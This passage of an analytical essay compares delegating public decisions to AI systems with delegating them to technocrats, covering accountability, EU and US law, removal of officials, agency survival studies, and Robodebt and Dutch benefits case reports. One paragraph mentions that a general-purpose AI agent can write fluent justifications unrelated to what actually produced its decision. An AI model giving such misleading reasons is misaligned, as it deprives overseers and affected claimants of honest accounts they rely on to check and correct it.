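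The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for an automated system over which they had little control. The front of a car is built to collapse in a crash so that the driver survives. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the system and the organisation that built it. Schmitz and Bryson cite her warning because their own proposal relies on human overseers.

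### A named person and what that person controls

The usual reply is that the law can name a responsible human. Albania has done so by making the prime minister directly responsible for Diella, and the UAE's minister for AI has said that the institution deploying an agent answers for any harm. Schmitz and Bryson also want responsibility to stay with people. They call a gap in responsibility an "ethics sink" when it goes unnoticed because people have wrongly treated a machine as the responsible party. In their view, ethics sinks come from technological and institutional design choices, so governments can avoid them.

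Their framework has three conditions. An agency should keep clear and just lines of human accountability, and its staff should be able to verify that a system works correctly. The agency should introduce AI only where doing so harms neither the bureaucracy's legitimacy nor its stewardship, by which they mean its role in keeping conditions stable over the long term.

Most of the difficulty is in the second condition. Schmitz and Bryson argue that officials can verify a system without understanding its mechanics, by comparing its inputs with its outputs. In their example, a system highlights disputed points in two documents, and an official can read the documents to check whether it found the right points. They conclude that this kind of check is always possible when people can read both the legislation and the system's output.

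That seems too optimistic for scoring models. Suppose a model gives a claimant a 70 per cent chance of having been overpaid. The official can't tell from the file whether 70 is right, and even a full investigation of that claimant would only show whether there was an overpayment. To check the score, someone would have to investigate a few hundred claimants with similar scores and see whether about 70 per cent had been overpaid. An agency can do that, but the official who signs individual decisions can't.

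Even when the file contains the answer, the official may not have time to find it. Suppose she works 420 minutes a day, needs 20 minutes to read a file properly and receives 210 files a day. She can read 21 and has to sign the other 189 more or less unread. If the system is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, about 21 of the 1,050 decisions that reach her in a five-day week are wrong, and her checks will catch about two of them, so she will sign the other 19.

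It is hard to say she deserves the blame for those 19, because the manager who sent her 210 files and whoever chose the score that triggers action both had more control over the errors. Schmitz and Bryson describe an older arrangement, which the political scientists Christopher Hood and Martin Lodge call the "public service bargain". Officials accept limits on their discretion in exchange for job security and little blame for decisions that follow the rules. The official with 210 files has given up her discretion without getting that protection from blame.

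People can also be made to answer for a mistake because they have the power to correct its cause, even if they don't deserve blame. In many parliamentary systems, ministers answer for mistakes by officials they have never met, because ministers can order and fund changes. By the same reasoning, the head of the agency or the minister should answer for the system as a whole, including its error rate and the number of files each official receives. The official should answer only for the checks she had the time, information and authority to make. A law that holds only the person who signs responsible is cheaper for the agency, but under it the people with the most control over the system face the fewest consequences for its mistakes.

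### Legal duties of human review and explanation

European Union law is meant to keep a person involved. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 25 May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply for contracts and explicit consent, but the person can then ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A third exception, which matters more to public bodies, allows automated decisions authorised by EU or national law if that law includes suitable safeguards.

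Because of the word "solely", an agency might have avoided this right by adding an official who approves everything. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. In February 2025, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on their data, and that a complicated formula alone isn't enough.

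The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many of those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee and override them, and must make overseers aware of automation bias. Public bodies must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These last requirements come close to the conditions for deserving responsibility, although it is unclear how much time per file overseers must have for their support to be sufficient. An amending law of July 2026 postponed the requirements for benefits systems until 2 December 2027.

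The United States has no general federal statute like Article 22 and relies mostly on older law about fair procedure. The Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that a state must offer a hearing before it ends someone's welfare payments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it did not require a hearing before disability benefits ended, and it told courts to weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of error and the likely value of further safeguards, and the government's interests. Neither ruling depends on whether a person or a machine made the first decision.

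A White House memorandum of April 2025 gave federal agencies a year to introduce minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, including human oversight and a way for affected people to seek human review and appeal. It allows waivers, and because it is an instruction within the executive branch, a later administration can withdraw it without Congress. All of these duties also rely on human reviewers catching a machine's mistakes, which experiments can test.

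### Administrative law as a model for overseeing AI

Courts already oversee delegates who know more than they do. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) argues that American administrative law, which governs public agencies, offers a model for delegating decisions to AI. He focuses mainly on AI systems that help govern other AI systems, for instance by setting the risk level at which a company must run a full safety evaluation. But he draws on rules written for public agencies, so most of his argument carries over to other public decisions.

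When Congress delegates power to an agency, it must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and it must be especially explicit about questions of major importance. An agency making a rule has to notify the public and consider comments. It must then give reasons and take account of all the evidence in the record. A judge who can't tell whether a limit on some chemical is right can still see whether the agency ignored half the studies. Courts also don't accept a justification the agency thought of afterwards.

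Caputo suggests similar requirements for AI. People would keep some decisions, and AI would handle others within narrow instructions, with reasons on record and final approval from an accountable human. He adds that algorithms are often, though not always, easier to explain and correct than people. Researchers who study the inner workings of AI models, or monitor the reasoning that models write out before they answer, might eventually give overseers more insight into AI than they have ever had into human agencies.

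The claim about inspection is strongest for simple systems. An agency can run the same file through a scoring model twice, changing only the claimant's nationality, and see whether the score changes. It can't do this reliably with a caseworker, who may well remember the first file. A general-purpose agent is harder to inspect because it can write a fluent justification that has little to do with what produced its decision. The rule about real reasons is meant to exclude such justifications, but whether overseers can detect them depends on research that is still developing, and Caputo calls his analysis preliminary.

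Ryan Calo and Danielle Keats Citron argued in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021) that legislatures give agencies so much power because agencies are expert and can adapt to new conditions. An agency that hands its work to software it doesn't understand gives up both qualities, and with them the justification for its power. Administrative law assumes that when a court demands reasons, someone at the agency can supply them. If only an engineer at the vendor can do so, a court can still strike down the decision, but the agency may have nobody who can make a better one.

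Calo and Citron want agencies to adopt technology that adds to the agencies' expertise, which is compatible with much of what Caputo proposes. But their objection means that his safeguards need an agency with enough knowledgeable staff, and an agency may stop replacing those people once AI does their work.

The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk raises a different problem in *Politics and Expertise* (2021), a book about scientific advice. She argues that experts make value judgements within apparently technical work, such as how much uncertainty to accept, and that citizens should be able to contest them. One of her proposals is a kind of science court, where experts argue for rival positions before a jury of citizens. A scoring model also contains such judgements. If an agency lowers the score that triggers an investigation, it will find more overpayments but also investigate more people who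 did nothing wrong. How many innocent people it should investigate for each overpayment found is a political question, and explaining each decision to the claimant doesn't answer it.

Administrative law can apply to this choice if the agency treats the score as a rule and asks the public to comment on it. An agency that treats the score as a setting in purchased software may never ask for comment. Caputo's model therefore seems to work well for decisions that agencies openly treat as delegations, but poorly for those they make through procurement.

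### Dismissing a commissioner and a central banker

Dismissal is a stronger form of control than review or explanation, which leave the delegate in place. In 2026, the United States changed its law on dismissing officials. Congress had long allowed the president to remove members of many regulatory commissions only "for cause", such as neglect of duty. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court upheld this limit for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law.

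The U.S. Supreme Court overruled that decision on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The case concerned Rebecca Slaughter, one of two FTC commissioners whom President Trump dismissed in March 2025. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. The Court held, by six votes to three, that protecting FTC commissioners from removal without cause violates the constitutional separation of powers. It reasoned that the commission exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, enforces them in its own proceedings and sues companies. The Constitution gives that power to the president, the Court said, so he must be able to remove at will those who exercise it under him.

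The holding itself covers only the FTC. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will too. The Court left open the status of specialised courts such as the Tax Court, and did not expressly decide whether presidents can remove officials who work under an agency head. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the Court also did not address civil-service protections. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that the opinion's broad language could give the president control over virtually all federal employees, although other precedents protect them.

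Chief Justice Roberts defended the result on grounds of accountability. When officials use power badly, he wrote, people should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". He also doubted that shielding commissioners from removal by the president had ever produced government by neutral experts, since it often makes them more dependent on Congress. Justice Sotomayor argued in dissent that the ruling overturned well over a century of law and practice.

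The Court reached a different result for the central bank on the same day. In August 2025, Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whose term runs until 2038, over an accusation, which she denies, that she made false statements on mortgage applications before joining the board. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court refused, by five votes to four, to lift a lower court's order keeping her in office while her lawsuit continues. It held that judges can review a president's claim of cause, and that Cook had not received the notice and chance to respond that the law required. It also held that the protection of Federal Reserve governors is constitutional, because the early national banks were also independent of the president.

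The Supreme Court did not decide whether Trump has cause to dismiss Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook. The majority said only that "cause" sets a "substantial threshold", which depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to a governor's duties. Four justices dissented, including Justice Barrett, who saw a "serious tension" with *Slaughter*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). The report describes the Federal Reserve as the only exception so far to the new general rule.

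Trump has since tried again to remove Cook. In October 2026 he set up a committee of three administration officials to advise him on whether there is cause. It has scheduled a closed hearing for 14 December (Ballard Spahr, *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook*, 2026). Cook has declined to attend, and her lawyer called the committee a façade for a decision already made (Los Angeles Times, *Federal Reserve’s Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*, 2026). She objects, among other things, that she would have to hand over documents immediately but would see the White House's evidence only a week before the hearing (CBS News, *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes*).

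Replacing human delegates may not change the policy either, because they can act against the wishes of the politician who chose them. Trump wants lower interest rates, and in May he appointed a new Federal Reserve chair, Kevin Warsh. The Fed still raised rates in September (The Straits Times, *Trump renews bid to fire Fed’s Cook with fresh White House inquiry*).

### A delegate without tenure

An AI system has none of Cook's protections. It has no fixed term, and, subject to the contract, an agency can generally switch it off or change its settings without showing cause, giving notice or holding a hearing. Under the theory in *Slaughter*, the system looks like an ideal subordinate because the person in charge can remove it at any time.

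The Court recognised in *Cook* that easy removal has a drawback. If a president could use any alleged misstep as a pretext for dismissal, governors would know it and might vote to keep their jobs. The threat of replacement doesn't affect a scoring model's output, so a model doesn't need tenure for that reason. But a minister who dislikes the scores can have someone adjust the model. Cook could go to court because she was a person losing an office, whereas a model can't sue, and its vendor may not object as long as the agency pays. If nobody has to publish the change, the claimants it affects may not know there is anything to challenge.

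A minister would also meet less of the resistance that Kulveit and colleagues expect from human staff. Schmitz and Bryson cite the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who argues that staff with varied moral outlooks make public services more stable, because some will question an instruction that others would accept.

Whether the delegate is a technocrat or an AI, being able to replace it doesn't make the delegation easy to end, though for different reasons. *Slaughter* makes it easier for a president to replace commissioners, but the FTC keeps its powers. Justice Gorsuch warned that Congress might need a veto-proof majority to take those powers back, since a president who controls them has little reason to give them up. That obstacle is political, and a large enough majority can remove it with a single vote.

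The obstacle to removing an AI system is more likely to be practical than legal. Legislatures deliberately wrote technocrats' protection from dismissal into statutes, so Congress could repeal it and the Court could strike it down. An agency's dependence on an AI system does not rest on such a statute, and neither a repeal nor a court ruling will supply the trained caseworkers the agency would need to replace the system.

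The vendor may also end the relationship. Schmitz and Bryson warn that a provider can go bankrupt or lose interest in a product, and that a system a government depends on can become a means of blackmail. If Cook left the Federal Reserve, six governors would remain to set interest rates, but a benefits agency whose only vendor withdrew might be unable to decide any claims until it found another.

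## What the records show about expert bodies

The power to dismiss experts deters bad work only if someone uses it when they do their jobs badly. People who compare technocrats with AI systems often assume that someone does, and that experts who receive power keep it for a long time. Researchers have tested the second assumption fairly thoroughly, but they know much less about whether bad results end experts' careers.

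### Whether poor results cost officials their jobs

The most direct evidence comes from Britain, which in 1989 began setting up executive agencies to run public services, each with a chief executive who has a good deal of autonomy. *What Explains Agency Heads' Length of Tenure?* (Moseley, Petrovsky and colleagues, 2017) uses survival analysis to study how long these chief executives stayed in the job between 1989 and 2012. This method can include those who were still in the job when the study ended, by counting their tenure up to the last date on which researchers observed it. It also gives the hazard rate, which here is the chance that a chief executive leaves in a given year, having stayed until then.

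Chief executives whose agencies performed worse than others retired somewhat sooner, and well before the usual retirement age. Moseley and colleagues take this as a sign that somebody encouraged them to leave. They found no evidence that a change in political control made chief executives more likely to retire, move elsewhere in the public sector or leave for a private company.

So poor performance does seem to have consequences, but they are milder than dismissal. Some of these people may also have retired early because they were tired of running a struggling agency. Poor performers in this group should be relatively easy to discipline, because the government set targets for their agencies and designed the model around performance. A regulator with a fixed term, whose decisions may take ten years to prove right or wrong, probably faces less risk of being penalized.

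Bad results were even less of a threat to the agencies themselves. James and colleagues (2015), in *The Politics of Agency Death*, studied the survival of British executive agencies over the same years and found that missing performance targets didn't make an agency more likely to close. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that received a lot of media attention. The replacements performed no better than the agencies they replaced. Performance had some effect on how long the heads of these agencies stayed, but ministers seem to have closed agencies mainly to make their mark.

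The evidence on central bankers is harder to interpret. Dreher, Sturm and de Haan (2008), in *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose Their Job?*, found across a large group of countries that governors were more likely to lose their posts after high inflation. This may not be discipline for poor performance, because a government that controls its central bank can cause the inflation and then dismiss the governor for it. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, treated frequent changes of governor as a sign that politicians were in charge. If a country replaces its governor every two years, a governor who hopes to stay has good reason to do what the government wants.

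Central bank governors can keep their jobs despite terrible results, or lose them after doing roughly what the textbook recommends. Gideon Gono ran Zimbabwe's central bank from 2003 to 2013, through a hyperinflation that destroyed the currency, and won a second term while it was happening. In March 2021, Turkey's president dismissed the governor Naci Ağbal two days after the central bank had raised interest rates to bring inflation down. These are extreme examples from countries with weak protection for central bankers, but they show why we can't judge from a count of dismissals how well dismissal works as a sanction for poor performance.

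### Careers that pull the wrong way

In Alesina and Tabellini's model, officials want to impress future employers. That motive helps the public only if those employers value the same things the public does. A bank that may hire a regulator next year might value her leniency as well as her skill.

In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that patent examiners in the United States granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, which is evidence of leniency. An examiner risks very little by being generous to one firm, because the public rarely notices a weak patent, while the firm notices straight away.

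deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, found nearly the opposite behaviour among lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces American financial law. On the whole, lawyers who later joined firms that defend companies against the commission had been tougher than their colleagues. Law firms want lawyers who can win cases, and a government lawyer shows that she can by winning them for the commission. The prospect of a later job seems to make officials more lenient or tougher depending on whether the future employer gains more from their favours or from their reputation.

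Adolph (2013) argued in *Bankers, Bureaucrats, and Central Bank Politics* that central bankers try to please the institutions that may employ them next. He found that those with backgrounds in private finance tended to deliver lower inflation than those with backgrounds in government. Selection may explain part of this difference, because a government that wants low inflation may choose a banker to run the central bank. Even so, it is hard to argue that technocrats simply apply neutral expertise when politicians leave them alone.

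An AI system's lack of a career is therefore partly an advantage. A scoring model can't go easy on a company in the hope of a job there, although the people who buy the model and choose its settings still can. What replaces the career motive matters a lot, but human experts are a lower standard of comparison than the theory alone would suggest.

### Why two counts of dead agencies disagree

Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, made the first serious attempt to test political scientists' long-held belief that government agencies almost never die. He found that about 15 per cent of the American federal agencies that existed in 1923 had gone by 1973.

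Lewis (2002) reached a very different result in *The Politics of Agency Termination*. He found that 251 of 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, excluding advisory commissions and a few other types, had ended by the close of 1997. The article gives this as 62 per cent, but 251 out of 426 is 59 per cent, the figure in his later work.

Part of the gap arises because the agencies were at risk of termination for different lengths of time, so yearly rates give a better comparison. Kaufman's 15 per cent over fifty years is about 0.3 per cent a year. Lewis's 251 terminations over a combined 6,550 years of agency existence come to about 3.8 per cent a year, roughly twelve times as high.

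Most of what remains probably comes from how Kaufman chose his agencies. Those that existed in 1923 had already survived the dangers that young agencies face. He also missed every agency created after 1923 and closed before 1973. Lewis criticised the sample on these grounds, and *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) reports that Kaufman admitted it was biased "heavily in favor of continuity".

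This bias can be large. Suppose a government creates ten agencies a year, of which five last for five years and five last for a century. After a hundred years, about 25 of the short-lived agencies and 500 of the long-lived ones will exist. Someone who studies only those 525 will conclude that 95 per cent of agencies are extremely durable, even though half of the agencies the government creates last only five years.

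Kaufman also looked only at agencies inside executive departments, which may be safer than independent ones. His sample is useful for judging how long established parts of government last, but Lewis's is more useful for judging how long a new delegation will last from the day it begins.

The more serious objection to Lewis is that he counted some reorganizations as terminations. He left out agencies that merely changed their names or moved whole into a larger body. But if an agency's name, location and functions all changed, he counted it as terminated, even though its staff and some of its work carried on. For example, the creation of the Drug Enforcement Administration ended four smaller narcotics agencies, which adds four terminations to the data even though the government was strengthening its commitment to drug enforcement.

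If half of Lewis's 251 terminations were really reorganisations, the share of organisations that died would fall to about 30 per cent, but the yearly rate would still be about six times Kaufman's. So the definition of termination probably isn't the main reason the two disagree about how often organisations die. It matters far more to anyone asking whether the government stopped doing the work, which Lewis acknowledges it rarely did.

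### When agencies are most at risk

Anthony Downs, an economist who wrote about bureaucracy in the 1960s, thought that agencies are most vulnerable when they are new and become steadily safer as they gain allies. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, tested this on 398 agencies from Lewis's data, excluding temporary ones. Of these, 227 had ended by 1997. The risk of an agency ending started low, peaked about five years after its creation and then mostly declined. It rose again at about 28 years, but relatively few agencies were that old, so the second rise may mean little.

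Their explanation is that politicians need time to learn which agencies are bad. An agency rarely makes the news, and when it does the news is usually bad. Politicians can't tell from one failure whether an agency is bad or just unlucky, and closing it is expensive and nearly irreversible, so they wait for more evidence. If a bad agency has a public failure every two years on average, and politicians close an agency after three, they will take six years on average to close a bad one. As bad agencies close, more of those that remain are good, so the risk of closure falls again.

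Carpenter and Lewis also found that agencies were less likely to be closed when the federal deficit was high. This is surprising if politicians close agencies to save money. But a closure also brings severance pay, disruption and the cost of having someone else do the work, so a government under financial pressure may be least able to afford one, even if it would save money later.

The pattern of risk fits the learning theory but doesn't prove it. Carpenter and Lewis controlled for changes of party but couldn't rule out another explanation, that agencies become more expensive to run after a few years. They also didn't test whether closures follow soon after failures. The British finding that missed targets don't lead to closure fits the theory less well, although a missed target is much less visible than a scandal.

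Boin and colleagues studied 63 organisations created at the start of President Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal, between 1933 and 1936. More than half were gone within twelve years, while 16 still existed in 2007. Organisations outside the existing bureaucracy were more likely to end during roughly their first five and a half years, and less likely to afterwards. Eleven of the 63 had a sunset clause, meaning a fixed end date or budget. The study found no statistically significant link between these clauses and how long an organisation lasted, but with only eleven cases an effect could easily go undetected. Some organisations did outlive the end their founders had planned.

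### Whether insulation makes agencies last

The founders of an agency often try to protect it from the next government. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, studied whether this works in 416 of the agencies created since 1946. He looked at five forms of protection from the president: a founding statute, exemption from the president's power to reorganise agencies, exemption from the normal White House budget review, fixed terms for leaders, and limits on how many leaders can come from one party. Agencies with each form of protection tended to last longer than those without it.

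Agencies exempt from budget review had an estimated chance of close to 60 per cent of lasting fifty years, compared with 20 per cent for others. Agencies with fixed terms had a chance of about 35 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent for those without. Fixed terms come closest to the protection from dismissal that the Supreme Court weakened in *Slaughter* and, for now, preserved for the Federal Reserve in *Cook*. They also had the weakest statistical support of the five, so this evidence gives only modest reason to think that protecting leaders from dismissal helps an agency survive.

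The fifty-year figures also need some caution. Lewis's data run from 1946 to 1997, so he could observe hardly any agency for fifty years, and the estimates depend heavily on the shape of the curve he fitted. Politicians may also give the strongest protection to agencies they would have kept anyway. Lewis controlled for what an agency did and for whether different parties controlled Congress and the White House when it began, which reduces this problem but can't remove it.

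His explanation is that insulated agencies stay closer to what Congress wants, so Congress has less reason to close them. He had to assume this closeness because nobody had a way to measure policy across so many agencies. If he is right, an agency's long life is partly a sign that Congress is satisfied with it. Other results are also consistent with political causes. In Lewis's 2002 article, an agency's yearly risk of termination was about two-thirds higher when the president was from a different party than the president who oversaw its creation.

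Britain is a useful test because its governments face fewer obstacles to abolishing an agency. A prime minister with a majority in the House of Commons can usually pass a law to do it, so we might expect delegations there to be fragile. *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism* (Greasley and Hanretty, 2014) studied 723 British bodies that operated at arm's length from ministers between 1985 and 2008. Of these, 420 were terminated, at a median age of ten years. But the political distance between the current government and the one that had created a body made no detectable difference to its risk of termination.

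This seems to conflict with the finding that ministers close their predecessors' agencies, but the two studies cover different bodies. Greasley and Hanretty left out executive agencies, which exist to deliver services and not to be independent. The studies also measured different things. A new minister may want changes even when her predecessor belonged to the same party, and a measure of left and right will miss that.

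A body's purpose mattered more. In any given year, regulators faced about half the risk of abolition that bodies representing consumers or other groups did. Greasley and Hanretty had expected this, because abolishing a regulator may frighten investors who relied on the government's promises. They couldn't show that regulators outlast bodies set up for technical expertise or for impartial decisions, such as awarding grants. Executive bodies and departments without a minister also faced about half the risk that advisory bodies did. Multiplying the two effects gives a regulator with executive powers about 27 per cent of the risk faced by an advisory body that represented some group.

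Greasley and Hanretty suggest that some bodies survive changes of government because they adjust to what the new ministers want. A regulator that does this may last for decades without having much power to resist a determined minister. Long survival is weak evidence that a delegation is locked in, because ministers may not have wanted to end it.

### A baseline for duration

The table compares the studies by yearly termination rate. For the last three rows, the rate is the number of terminations divided by the total years for which researchers observed the bodies. Kaufman's rate is his 15 per cent spread evenly over fifty years.

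| Study | Bodies | Share that ended | Average yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | US agencies that existed in 1923, followed to 1973 | 15% | 0.3% |
| Lewis, 2002 | 426 US agencies created from 1946 to 1997 | 59% | 3.8% |
| Boin and colleagues | 63 New Deal organisations, followed to 2007 | 75% | 2.5% |
| Greasley and Hanretty | 723 British arm's-length bodies, 1985 to 2008 | 58% | 7.4% |

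If the risk of being closed were the same at every age, half of a group of new agencies would be gone after about 18 years at Lewis's rate and about 9 years at the British rate. The British rate is higher partly because nearly half of the British observations come from advisory bodies, which are easy to close and which Lewis left out.

Neither rate quite fits the comparison with AI, which concerns human bodies that make decisions. In Lewis's 2004 estimates, an American regulatory agency had about a 48 per cent chance of lasting fifty years, or an average loss of about 1.5 per cent a year. Other agencies had a 25 per cent chance, or a loss of about 2.7 per cent a year. A regulator is therefore not permanent, but it will probably outlast most of the politicians who created it.

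These rates may even be high compared with those of organisations in general. Glor (2013) reviewed studies of how often organisations die and was surprised to find the highest average rate in the American federal government, above the private sector. The comparison depends heavily on whether researchers count mergers as deaths in both sectors.

### Central banks keep their doors open

Governments almost never abolish a central bank, so survival studies reveal little about the best-known technocrats, and the law is a better measure. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti scored central banks' legal independence from 0 to 1, based on how the governor gets and loses the job, who decides policy, what goals the bank has and how far it must lend to the government. *Central Bank Independence in the World* (Garriga, 2016) applied this index to 182 countries from 1970 to 2012 and recorded the direction of each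 legal reform. *The Political Economy of Reforms in Central Bank Design* (Romelli, 2022) introduced a broader index covering 154 countries from 1972 to 2017.

Both datasets record a large rise in central banks' legal independence, especially in the 1990s, and many more reforms that increased it than reduced it. But these gains can be reversed. In 2012, for instance, Argentina changed its central bank's charter to widen the bank's goals and let it lend more to the government.

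A count of reversals is still a rough guide to who holds power. Limits on lending to the government make up half of the Cukierman index, so a law that relaxes them can sharply lower a country's score while the governor continues to set interest rates. Conversely, a president who dismisses one governor after another may control interest rates without changing the law, leaving the index unchanged.

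### Where the power goes when an agency ends

A government that abolishes an agency usually gives its work to another agency, and only occasionally ends the delegation. Lewis wrote in 2004 that in almost all cases an agency's functions pass to new or existing agencies. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created the Surface Transportation Board to do the commission's remaining work. In 2003 Britain replaced its Independent Television Commission with Ofcom, a larger regulator that also took over from four other bodies. Both commissions count as abolished, but ministers and legislators did not take over the work of either.

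Carpenter and Lewis quote Hazel O'Leary, the energy secretary in 1996, when Republicans wanted to abolish her department. She told Congress that the overwhelming majority of the department's programmes would continue anyway. The department was never closed, and O'Leary had an obvious interest in making this claim. But the department did have legal duties that somebody would have had to carry out unless Congress repealed them.

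There are exceptions. Congress eliminated the Bureau of Mines in 1995, along with its staff and most of its functions. But ending a function doesn't necessarily give elected politicians a new decision to make. After the United States deregulated its airlines and closed the Civil Aeronautics Board, the airlines set the fares that the board had once controlled.

Politicians can also take a power back from an agency without abolishing it. After the 2010 election, Britain's new government considered abolishing the Food Standards Agency, then kept it but returned food labelling to departments led by ministers. A study of agency survival would not detect this change, or a budget cut that left an agency unable to do its work. Carpenter and Lewis acknowledge the problem with budget cuts but think such cases are rare.

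The yearly rates in the table therefore don't measure how often elected politicians take back a delegated decision. They include many cases in which one expert body replaced another and leave out cases like food labelling. Their closest equivalent for AI is how often public bodies switch from one system to another.

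## Case reports of automated public decisions that failed

Inquiries, courts and auditors have examined a few automated decision systems closely enough to establish who knew about the errors and who eventually stopped them. Four come up often in arguments about AI in government: Australia's Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a home-care algorithm in Arkansas and a fraud-detection system in Michigan. All four predate today's AI agents, and most applied fixed rules. A fifth case, from 2025, involves a language model.

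### Robodebt

Income support in Australia depends on what a person actually earns in each fortnight. The Department of Human Services, which paid it, had long compared recipients' declarations with tax records, but treated a discrepancy only as a reason to investigate. A compliance officer then contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to supply more detail. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of official inquiry, reported on the Robodebt scheme in 2023. According to its overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023), officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year and picked those most likely to contain a large overpayment.

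Robodebt cut out most of this work. It prompted recipients to explain the discrepancy online. If they didn't, or if they confirmed the employer's figure, it divided that figure equally among the fortnights in the period the employer had given, often a whole year. It then raised a debt for any fortnight in which the average was more than the person could earn without losing benefit.

Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly declaring that she earned nothing. Her tax record shows A$13,000, which averages A$500 a fortnight over the year. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (a made-up rate), the system calculates that she was overpaid A$200 in each of the 13 fortnights and bills her for A$2,600 that she does not owe.

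A person could make this mistake without a computer, and compliance officers had occasionally averaged incomes too. But in *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, Meers, Durvasula and colleagues at the Commonwealth Ombudsman explain that the department's guidelines allowed averaging only after an officer had tried every possible way to get the actual figures.

The first warning came in late 2014, before the scheme began, when lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that reached Cabinet in March 2015 didn't mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was necessary. After pilots in 2015, the government launched the full online system in September 2016. By January 2017, the press was reporting many cases of people with demonstrably wrong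 debts.

The Ombudsman's office then investigated. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) criticised how the system treated people but accepted its calculations, and ministers cited the report for years as proof that the scheme was lawful. The Royal Commission found that officials had given the Ombudsman an untrue explanation of the 2014 advice. Members of an appeals tribunal also set aside individual debts because averaging couldn't prove them. The department recalculated those debts and carried on averaging everyone else's income. In August 2018 an outside law firm concluded in a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, but nobody asked the firm to finish it.

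Two recipients then took the government to the Federal Court. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaging alone couldn't establish a debt. On 19 November the responsible minister announced that the department would stop relying on averaging alone. The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials in the other department who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct, including Scott Morrison, who had approved the proposal's development as a minister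 and later became prime minister. The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because their key statements to its investigators would not be admissible in a criminal court.

### What happened when officials' time was no longer a limit

The Royal Commission's figures allow a rough comparison of the volume of work before and after automation. Officers had reviewed about 20,000 files a year, and from September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 notifications a week:

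20,000 × 52 = 1,040,000 a year

That is 52 times as many. But a notification only asked for an explanation, and the department paused the system in January 2017 to fix some of its faults, so 52 overstates the increase in debts. By 27 January 2017, less than seven months after a limited release of the online system, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging. Officers would have needed about five years to review that many files. Information Age reports that 526,000 people received debt notices over the whole scheme. That averages about 131,500 a year over four years, between six and seven times the old number of reviews, not all of which had led to a debt.

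A shortage of officers is usually a reason to automate, but here it had also protected many people who had done nothing wrong, because officers chose the strongest cases first. The Royal Commission thought the officers had probably already found most of the money owed for those years. The government nevertheless planned to pursue 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, which would have taken officers 43 years at the old rate. A busy officer would sensibly have left most of the additional cases alone.

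### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance and can demand it back if it later decides they weren't entitled to it. From 2013, it used a model to score applications by how likely they were to contain errors, and officials checked those with the highest scores. The Dutch data-protection authority found in 2020 that the model had used applicants' nationality as an indicator of risk. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials weren't told why a particular application had scored highly.

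The model selected which parents to check, but most of the damage came from what officials did next. According to NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020), the authority had treated parents as fraudsters since 2012 if they filled in a document incorrectly or paid too little of their own contribution. The model was introduced in 2013. A parent who couldn't account for a small amount might have to repay the entire allowance, often tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019.

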